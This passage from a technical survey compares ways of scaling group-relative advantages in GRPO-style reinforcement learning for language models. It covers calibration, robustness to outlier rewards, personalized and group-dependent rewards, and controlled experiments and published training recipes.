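The first test used a minimal model that assigns a probability to each of 99 possible predictions, from 0.01 to 0.99. The data were 10,000 simulated questions in 20 categories, each with its own true probability. GRPO's predictions went to 0.01 for categories with a true probability below 0.5 and to 0.99 for those above. The other methods recovered the true probabilities.

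In a second experiment, Qwen3-4B predicted whether reducing the activity of a gene would strongly affect a given pattern of gene expression in cells. The outcomes came from a real laboratory screen that used the gene-editing technology CRISPR, and the test covered genes whose effects were not in the training data. The table shows the calibration error, which is the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, and the AUROC, the chance that a random positive case gets a higher prediction than a random negative one:

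| Method | Calibration error, simulated | AUROC, simulated | Calibration error, genes | AUROC, genes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.75 | 0.292 | 0.69 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.036 | 0.72 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.040 | 0.72 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.82 | 0.038 | 0.72 |

The first two rows differ only in the division, so comparing them isolates its effect. Accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 was almost the same for all four methods, at 75% on the simulated data and 67% to 68% on the gene data, so a benchmark that counts only right and wrong answers would not have revealed the problem. On the simulated data, neither reusing responses for ten updates nor clipping much more tightly changed the results noticeably.

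GRPO probably looks worse on the gene data than it would in practice. Its validation reward began to fall early, but Bereket and Leskovec evaluated it at the late checkpoint that was best for the other methods, to see where its predictions would end up. An engineer watching the validation reward would have stopped training sooner.

### One faulty score in a group

A single extreme score shrinks the differences between the other responses' GRPO advantages. Li, Tian and colleagues proved in *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (September 2026) that these differences vanish as the score grows without limit. In a group of $G$ responses, the outlier's advantage approaches the maximum of $\sqrt{G-1}$, and all the others approach $-1/\sqrt{G-1}$.

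They also prove that replacing the mean with a robust center, such as the median, is not enough. If the divisor still grows with the outlier, the other responses remain indistinguishable. If the divisor stays small, the outlier's advantage becomes huge. They therefore limit each reward's distance $u$ from the center before computing the spread, using the function

$$\chi_\kappa(u) = \frac{u}{\sqrt{1 + (u/\kappa)^2}},$$

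which is close to $u$ for small distances and never exceeds $\kappa$. Suppose four responses should score 0, 1, 2 and 3, but a fault turns the 3 into 103. A simplified version of their method, with the median as the center and $\kappa = 2$, gives the advantages in the last row:

| Treatment | Score 0 | Score 1 | Score 2 | Faulty 103 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean only | −26.5 | −25.5 | −24.5 | +76.5 |
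| GRPO | −0.60 | −0.58 | −0.55 | +1.73 |
| Bounded distances | −0.99 | −0.40 | +0.40 | +1.65 |

Subtracting only the mean preserves the differences between the three sound scores, but the outlier dominates the update. Bounding the distances preserves most of the contrast between the sound scores and gives the outlier a moderate advantage. The faulty response still gets the highest advantage, because no statistic based on the scores alone can distinguish an error from an exceptional success. Bounding also changes the objective, since it gives less credit for large rewards even when they are correct. For rewards with a known range, Li and colleagues recommend a $\kappa$ above that range, which keeps this distortion small.

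They report improvements over GSPO, a variant of GRPO that clips probability ratios for whole responses, on mathematics, summarization and tool-call annotation. The full method also makes these ratios more robust, so the gains don't come from the reward statistics alone.

### Users with different preferences

A group standard deviation also discards information about how much a difference in reward matters to a particular kind of user. In March 2026, Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, proposed sorting users into clusters and standardizing each reward with the mean $\mu_p$ and standard deviation $\sigma_p$ of all earlier rewards for the user's cluster. If $\mu_G$ and $\sigma_G$ are the statistics of the current group and $A_i$ is the GRPO advantage, the new advantage is

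$$\frac{r_i - \mu_p}{\sigma_p} = \frac{\sigma_G}{\sigma_p}\,A_i + \frac{\mu_G - \mu_p}{\sigma_p}.$$

They argue that GRPO favors the majority because some preferences are easier to satisfy and earn higher rewards. However, all responses in a group answer the same user's prompt, so subtracting the group mean already removes that difference. The first term is useful because it makes the differences between nearly tied responses small again while allowing each cluster its own scale. The second term shifts every response in the group by the same amount, which mostly adds noise. If a cluster has a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.2, rewards of 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53 become 1.00, 1.05, 1.10 and 1.15. The differences are suitably small, but the values are all positive, so the update pushes toward all four responses.

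One of their tests used MovieLens-1M, which contains the viewing histories of about 6,000 people. The model had to pick which of four movies a user watched next. Qwen3-8B answered 65.8% of test questions correctly with the cluster statistics and 63.8% with GRPO. Training with ten clusters also earned more reward than training with a single cluster, which amounts to a running average over all users. This suggests that clustering helps, but either the better baseline or the separate scales could explain the gain. Subtracting the group mean and dividing by $\sigma_p$ would separate the two effects and also remove the noisy offset.

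### Rewards that depend on the rest of the group

Even subtracting a mean can change the objective if a response's reward depends on the other responses, as it does when the reward includes a bonus for differing from them. The proof that a baseline leaves the objective unchanged then fails, because the other responses' rewards are no longer independent of the response being scored.

In November 2026, *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* worked out the resulting update. For a response $y$, let $\mathrm{own}(y)$ be its expected reward and $\mathrm{ext}(y)$ the expected total reward of the other $G-1$ responses when $y$ is in the group. The gradient of the group's average reward gives each response the multiplier $\mathrm{own}(y) + \mathrm{ext}(y)$, because a response should get credit for helping the others. Subtracting the group mean gives, up to a constant factor,

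$$\mathrm{own}(y) - \frac{1}{G-1}\,\mathrm{ext}(y).$$

A response's effect on the other responses' rewards now has the wrong sign, so the response gains by lowering them. The same holds for RLOO. With two responses, any bonus that both receive for being different cancels in $r_1 - r_2$, and neither the policy gradient nor dividing by the standard deviation restores it. With four responses, the bonus keeps a third of its proper weight, and with eight, three sevenths. Multiplying the bonus by 3 for four responses, or by 7/3 for eight, corrects this if the bonus depends only on how different two responses are. If it also depends on their quality, no multiplier is guaranteed to work.

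The paper's correction, Team-GRPO, gives response $i$ the advantage

$$R - \frac{G}{G-1}\,R_{-i},$$

where $R$ is the total reward of the group and $R_{-i}$ is the total that the other responses would earn without response $i$. The second term doesn't depend on response $i$, so it is a valid baseline. For $G \ge 4$, the variance is 1.1 to 2.1 times that of RLOO at the same scale. With two responses, the method needs a separate estimate for the second term, because a single response has nothing to differ from.

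The paper tested the correction by training a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model to reproduce the distribution of human answers to survey questions from GlobalOpinionQA. A suitable reward for this task is higher for answers that are common among people and lower when a response repeats the other one. With two responses per question, subtracting the group mean cancels the penalty for repetition and leaves only the preference for common answers. As the theory predicts, training with the group mean made the model give the majority answer almost every time. Its squared error relative to the human distribution rose from 0.20 before training to 0.49, while Team-GRPO reduced it to 0.08.

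## What controlled comparisons and published training recipes show

Researchers test whether the divisor matters in practice by training the same model on the same data several times, changing only how they scale the advantages. Ge and colleagues, who defend GRPO's division with their curvature theory, compared three versions that all subtract the group mean. One divides by the group standard deviation, another divides by the standard deviation over the whole minibatch (the part of a batch used in a single gradient step), and the third doesn't divide at all.

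### Three ways of scaling at 1.5 and 7 billion parameters

The smaller runs started from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. Ge and colleagues split GSM8K into 4,695 easy and 1,909 hard questions, using another language model to judge difficulty. They trained for 500 iterations, each with 64 questions and eight responses per question. The table gives final accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation across three seeds:

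| Divisor | GSM8K, easy | GSM8K, hard | MATH, level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group standard deviation | 97.2 ± 0.4 | 87.1 ± 1.2 | 58.3 ± 0.9 |
| Minibatch standard deviation | 96.1 ± 0.5 | 85.3 ± 1.3 | 55.7 ± 1.1 |
| None | 95.1 ± 0.6 | 84.2 ± 1.5 | 54.1 ± 1.3 |

The ranking is the same in all three columns, but some of the gaps are uncertain with only three seeds. On the hard questions, dividing by the group standard deviation beat the minibatch version by 1.8 points (standard error about 1.0) and beat no division by 2.9 points (standard error about 1.1). Chance could still produce gaps of that size. The advantage over no division is more certain on the easy questions (2.1 points, standard error 0.4) and on MATH (4.2 points, standard error 0.9).

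Ge and colleagues distinguish three phases of training. In the first 100 iterations, all versions performed alike. Many groups produced no gradient, and the remaining questions had similar success rates, so dividing by the group or the minibatch standard deviation had nearly the same effect. Between iterations 100 and 300, success rates spread out and the versions separated. On the hard questions, accuracy at iteration 300 was about 85% with the group standard deviation, 80% with the minibatch one and 78% with neither. After iteration 300, the lead of the group standard deviation over no division shrank from about 7 points to 3. In this last phase, the gradients of different questions overlapped more, which weakens the theoretical case for separate step sizes. All versions were also close to 100% on the easy questions, which left little room for a gap.

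At 7 billion parameters, Ge and colleagues ran two experiments with different results. In the first, they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 256 MATH problems of all difficulty levels and measured accuracy on those same problems, 68% of which the model could already solve. Averaged over the last three evaluations and three seeds, dividing by the group standard deviation gave 85.9% accuracy, dividing by the minibatch standard deviation gave 85.4%, and not dividing gave 86.1%. These three results are indistinguishable, since each has a standard deviation of 0.6 points across seeds. IS-GRPO, their variant that picks questions in proportion to the spread of their rewards, reached 87.1%. The improvement probably comes from no longer generating responses to solved problems.

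The second experiment trained only on the harder levels, 3 to 5, and tested on problems from the AMC, a mathematics competition for high-school students. After 400 iterations, dividing by the group standard deviation scored about 2 points higher than dividing by the minibatch standard deviation and about 6 points higher than not dividing. The experiment used a single seed and a small test set, and on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME the same runs showed only a slight trend in favor of dividing.

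Ge and colleagues attribute the contrast to the number of unsolved problems of varying difficulty, which was high in the second experiment and low in the first. This fits their theory, but the two experiments also measured different things, and only the first had more than one seed.

### Differences within the noise

In October 2026, Hou compared Dr. GRPO with standard GRPO on GSM8K, using a 1-billion-parameter model, eight responses per question and two seeds. Dr. GRPO's lead was no larger than the gap between two runs of the same variant. In Hou's longer runs of standard GRPO, which lasted 200 steps, which seed looked better depended on when training stopped. One seed peaked at 55.3% at step 150 and then lost 3.3 points, while the other ended at its maximum of 53.6%.

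Clipping had a clearer effect in the same setup. When Hou took 32 consecutive gradient steps on each batch of responses, accuracy stayed at its usual level with GRPO's clipping and was 3.5 to 6.3 points lower without it.

Chu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *GPG*, tested the division on a larger model. Their method, group policy gradient, subtracts the group mean and uses neither clipped probability ratios nor a KL penalty. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH problems and tested it on five mathematics benchmarks. The table shows the average accuracy in percent, along with the two smallest benchmarks:

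| Method | Average of five | AIME 2024 | AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 43.7 | 16.7 | 62.5 |
| Dr. GRPO | 43.7 | 26.7 | 50.0 |
| GPG, no division | 43.9 | 23.3 | 52.5 |
| GPG, group standard deviation | 45.3 | 23.3 | 60.0 |
| GPG, no division, corrected for silent groups | 47.8 | 30.0 | 62.5 |

Chu and colleagues conclude that removing the division did not clearly improve on GRPO, contrary to what the Dr. GRPO paper had suggested. Within GPG, their results favor keeping the division by 1.4 points on the five-benchmark average. But they report one figure per method without an error estimate, and three AMC problems account for the whole gain, because the AMC has only 40 problems and each one changes the average by half a point.

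The Interconnects post *Recent reasoning research* also notes that Dr. GRPO did not improve final performance. As a rule of thumb for new reinforcement learning algorithms, it recommends assuming that gains probably come mostly from tuning or other confounding variables unless the method beats its baseline by something like a factor of two.

The last row of the table points to one such variable. Silent groups contribute no gradient, but they still count when the code averages over the batch, so the update shrinks as they become more common. Chu and colleagues correct for this by multiplying the gradient by $B/(B-M)$, where $B$ is the number of examples in the batch and $M$ the number in silent groups. The factor ranged from 1.5 to 4.0 during training, but it is the same for every question in a batch, so it changes only the step size. Average accuracy still rose by 3.9 points, more than with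 any change of divisor in the table, although six problems from the AIME and AMC account for 3.3 of those points.

Chu and colleagues suspect that GRPO's division helps for the same reason, because the average group standard deviation falls as more groups become silent. However, GRPO divides each group by its own standard deviation, which doesn't depend on how many other groups are silent. The division therefore doesn't correct for silent groups, though it does make updates larger throughout training.

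### When a new divisor is also a new step size

Removing a divisor changes the size of the gradient, so a comparison at one learning rate may actually be testing the effect of the learning rate. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* calculates that, without division by the standard deviation, advantages are nearly 3 times smaller for groups of eight and up to 10 times smaller for groups of 64 to 128 in the extreme cases, where only one response is right or only one is wrong. For evenly split groups, advantages are half as large at any group size.

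Removing the division by response length has a much larger effect. The paper estimates that it makes the loss about 1,000 to 30,000 times larger, a factor equal to the number of tokens in a response. This applies if the code sums over tokens without a new divisor. Dividing by a constant instead can make the loss smaller. If the constant is 3,000, a response of 1,000 tokens has a third of its previous weight.

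As noted earlier, Adam removes much of this. Its step for each parameter is

$$\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v} + \varepsilon},$$

where $m$ and $v$ are running means of the gradient and of its square, $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant, typically $10^{-8}$. A constant factor in all gradients cancels unless the gradients are small enough for $\varepsilon$ to matter. A factor of 3 therefore makes almost no difference, while a factor of 10,000 can shrink some gradients to the size of $\varepsilon$ and so reduce the steps.

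Adam does not completely cancel a factor that changes during training, as Ge and colleagues note. With common settings, $m$ mostly reflects the last ten steps and $v$ the last thousand. If the gradients become half as large after 250 steps, Adam's steps soon shrink by half, and another 250 steps later they are still about a third smaller than at the start. If the code divides by a standard deviation that has also halved, the gradients and the steps keep their original size. With 0/1 rewards, the batch standard deviation halves when the success rate rises from 50% to 93%, which can easily happen in a successful run.

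Gradient clipping, which is different from PPO's clipping of probability ratios, also limits the effect of scale by shortening any gradient whose norm exceeds a threshold, often 1. But it can change how much batches count relative to each other. Suppose two batches produce gradients with norms of 0.2 and 0.6. With a threshold of 1, clipping changes neither, so the second gradient stays three times as long as the first. If a new divisor makes both 2.5 times as large, the norms are 0.5 and 1.5, and clipping reduces the second to 1, only twice the first. If removing the length divisor makes both 1,000 times as large, clipping reduces both to 1, which removes the difference in size between them.

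In Hou's learning-rate sweep, accuracy after 80 steps was 52.6% at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, 45.4% at a rate about three times lower and 37.2% at one three times higher. These are single runs, but a threefold change lowered accuracy by 7 to 15 points, compared with a 4-point difference between the GRPO variants. Because of Adam, dropping a divisor of 1/3 has much less effect than cutting the learning rate by a factor of three. Still, even a small part of that effect could hide a real difference between variants or create a false one.

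Ge and colleagues controlled for learning rate most carefully. At 1.5 billion parameters, they tried five learning rates for each version, with three seeds each. They then reported all versions at the rate that worked best for the version without division, so a poorly chosen rate can't explain why that version came last. They say the results were qualitatively similar when each version used its own best rate.

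However, a constant learning rate can't reproduce a factor that changes over time, and the results suggest that such a factor helped. Dividing by the minibatch standard deviation doesn't change the relative weights of the prompts in a minibatch, yet it scored 1.0, 1.1 and 1.6 points higher than no division on the three tests. That is 38% to 48% of the gain from dividing by the group standard deviation. These differences are uncertain too, but they suggest that a good part of GRPO's gain over no division came from changing the step size over time rather than from weighting prompts differently.

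### Larger comparisons on mathematics

*Part I* tested the divisor on the base models Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, with 128 prompts per batch, eight responses per prompt and a single learning rate. The training data were either 5,000 easy or 5,000 hard problems, and accuracy was measured on six mathematics benchmarks. When all versions subtracted the group mean, dividing by the batch standard deviation worked better than dividing by the group's. Ge and colleagues found the opposite ranking.

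The paper suggests that dividing by the batch standard deviation prevents excessive updates by making gradients smaller. The batch standard deviation is usually larger than the standard deviation within a group because it includes differences between prompts. In the earlier example, where three of four answers to the easy question and one of four to the hard question were correct, it is 0.5 for the batch and 0.43 for each group. But if smaller updates explain the better result, a lower learning rate might have helped GRPO just as much. The paper presents these results as training curves, so the size of the improvement is hard to judge.

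*Part I* also tested removing the standard deviation altogether. On easy problems, this made training more stable and improved accuracy. The rewards on these problems soon became nearly identical, so dividing by their small standard deviation greatly enlarged the updates. On hard problems, the rewards stayed spread out and the division made little difference. According to a figure caption, the standard deviation was removed from batch standardization, so the result is probably better evidence about whitening over the batch than about GRPO's division. It is consistent with the objection by Qi and colleagues that whitening keeps updates large after the policy has little left to learn.

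The largest study comes from Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, which used more than 400,000 GPU-hours in total. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 53,000 mathematics problems, with 48 problems per batch and 16 responses each. Instead of comparing accuracies at a single point, they fitted a curve to the success rate on 1,000 held-out problems:

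$$R(C) = R_0 + (R_{\max} - R_0)\,\frac{1}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{b}}.$$

Here $C$ is the computing time used so far, $R_0$ is the success rate at the start and $R_{\max}$ is the ceiling that training approaches. Training achieves half of the total gain by $C_{\text{mid}}$, and the exponent $b$ sets how steeply the curve rises. The fit distinguishes methods that learn faster from methods that reach a higher ceiling.

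Dividing by the group standard deviation, dividing by the batch standard deviation and not dividing at all gave similar results. Khatri and colleagues chose the batch version because they considered it theoretically sound and marginally better. Three repeated runs of their final recipe, ScaleRL, gave an uncertainty of about ±0.02, or 2 percentage points, in the ceiling. The study therefore rules out a large effect of this choice on the ceiling in this setting, but it could have missed an effect as small as most of the gaps Ge and colleagues report.

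Numerical precision mattered much more. Computing the model's last layer with 32-bit numbers raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, because it reduced mismatches between the probabilities computed by the generation code and the training code. Replacing DAPO's loss with one that handles outdated responses differently also raised the ceiling substantially. Khatri and colleagues later reversed one choice at a time in the complete recipe, using 16,000 GPU-hours per run. Most versions reached similar ceilings and differed mainly in how fast they learned.

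The same study also found that leaving silent groups out of the average raised the ceiling. Chu and colleagues made the same correction with their factor $B/(B-M)$ and found a benefit with different models. Permanently dropping problems once the policy had solved them at least 90% of the time also raised the ceiling. GRPO's division, by contrast, gives such problems extra weight.

The evidence on loss averaging is less consistent. Khatri and colleagues got the highest ceiling by averaging over all tokens in each prompt's group and then over prompts, rather than per response or over all tokens in the batch. In *Part I*, per-token averaging worked better for the base model Qwen3-8B-Base, but per-response averaging worked better on most datasets for Qwen3-8B, which had already been trained further. These findings and the mixed results for ΔL Normalization and Balanced Aggregation suggest that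 the best averaging rule depends on the model and its response lengths.

Mistral compared the same three kinds of scaling while developing its reasoning model and reported no significant difference in benchmark performance or in how response length grew (*Magistral*, 2025). It chose to divide by the minibatch standard deviation to avoid the difficulty bias.

### Agents and graded rewards

Scaling made its largest difference in an experiment with agents, models that complete a task through a series of actions. *SeeUPO* (2026) trained Qwen3-14B on AppWorld, which simulates everyday apps, and on BFCL, which tests whether a model calls software functions correctly. All versions began with group-relative advantages. The table shows the average success rate over four attempts, in percent:

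| Further normalization | AppWorld | BFCL v4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.9 | 54.3 | 47.1 |
| Group level | 62.4 | 58.2 | 60.3 |
| Batch level | 63.6 | 58.0 | 60.8 |

Normalization raised the average by more than 13 points, mostly because of higher scores on AppWorld. The two forms of normalization performed almost equally well, although only the group version changes the relative weights of prompts within a batch. The gain therefore seems to come mainly from larger updates, and the version without normalization might have caught up with a higher learning rate.

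The effect of dividing by the group standard deviation also depends on how much that deviation varies between groups. With 0/1 rewards and eight responses, GRPO can scale one mixed group at most 1.5 times as much as another. The limit rises to 2.1 with 16 responses and 4.0 with 64. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) uses this limit to explain why the division makes little difference in mathematics when groups are small.

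The paper also tested simulated control tasks, in which rewards are not limited to 0 and 1. Versions with and without the division had average scores within 0.003 of each other at every batch size, with one exception. In a pendulum task, the version with the division fell behind when episodes lasted only 25 steps. At that length, the total reward from some starting positions hardly varied between attempts, and the division gave these positions as much weight as those where there was most to learn. With 200 steps, the standard deviations of most groups were within a factor of three of each other, and the two versions performed alike.

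Graded rewards for text can produce the near-ties described earlier. To keep advantages small in those cases, *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) multiplies the centered rewards by a fixed factor of 6 instead of dividing them by the group standard deviation. Rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 then give advantages of up to ±3, while rewards of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55 give at most ±0.3. In its test, with all other settings the same, the fixed factor led to faster improvement and a higher peak reward than dividing by the standard deviation.

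Multiplying by 6, which is equivalent to dividing every group by about 0.17, makes this a fairer test than dropping the divisor because it keeps the advantages from becoming very small. But the best fixed factor depends on the typical spread of the rewards, so some of the improvement could again come from a better step size. Success was also measured by the training reward rather than by an independent judgment of the responses.

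*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* also reports results with and without the division for its survey-question experiment. With two responses per question, the squared error relative to the human distribution was 0.508 with the division and 0.491 without it. With four responses, it was 0.207 with the division and 0.181 without it. The division was at most slightly harmful, and increasing the group size reduced the error far more than removing the division did.

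### What developers use

Most published recipes use the same baseline, but their divisors differ. The table lists recipes that specify all three choices. Lite PPO is the combination *Part I* recommends after its experiments.

| Recipe | Baseline | Divisor | Loss averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) | Group mean | Group standard deviation | Per response |
| DAPO (2025) | Group mean | Group standard deviation | Per token within each group |
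| Dr. GRPO (2025) | Group mean | None | Constant divisor |
| GPG (2025) | Group mean | None, with a correction for silent groups | Per token within each group |
| Lite PPO (2025) | Group mean | Batch standard deviation | Per token |
| ScaleRL (2025) | Group mean | Batch standard deviation | Per token within each group |

Magistral also subtracts a group mean and divides by a standard deviation computed over many prompts (batch scaling). Magistral and ScaleRL both found little or no difference in performance between the options they compared, and gave theoretical reasons for choosing this one. The popularity of batch scaling is therefore weak evidence that it trains better models.

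Some developers deliberately don't divide graded rewards by their standard deviation. *CUA-Gym* (2026) describes training agents that operate a computer, using models of up to 397 billion parameters. For each task, it samples 16 attempts and subtracts only their mean reward. The paper's stated reason is that the rewards already share a scale from 0 to 1, and dividing by the standard deviation would amplify noise in groups with nearly equal rewards. Its account of this choice doesn't include a comparison with training that does divide.

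Some recipes use algorithms other than GRPO. According to Interconnects, Moonshot trained Kimi k1.5 with a form of policy mirror descent, another policy-gradient method, and used a baseline estimated from sampled rewards, much as GRPO does. Open-Reasoner-Zero used PPO with a learned value function and no KL penalty. Its developers reported that GRPO had not worked for them.

Researchers can inherit these choices from a software library without noticing. According to Interconnects, TRL, a widely used open-source library, already had an option to turn off the division by the standard deviation when the Dr. GRPO paper appeared. The audit by Liu and colleagues showed that the PPO code in TRL, verl and OpenRLHF averaged the loss per response. Two papers that report using "GRPO" may therefore have trained with different divisors and averaging rules. Reproducing their results also requires knowing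 the group size and how the code treats silent groups.
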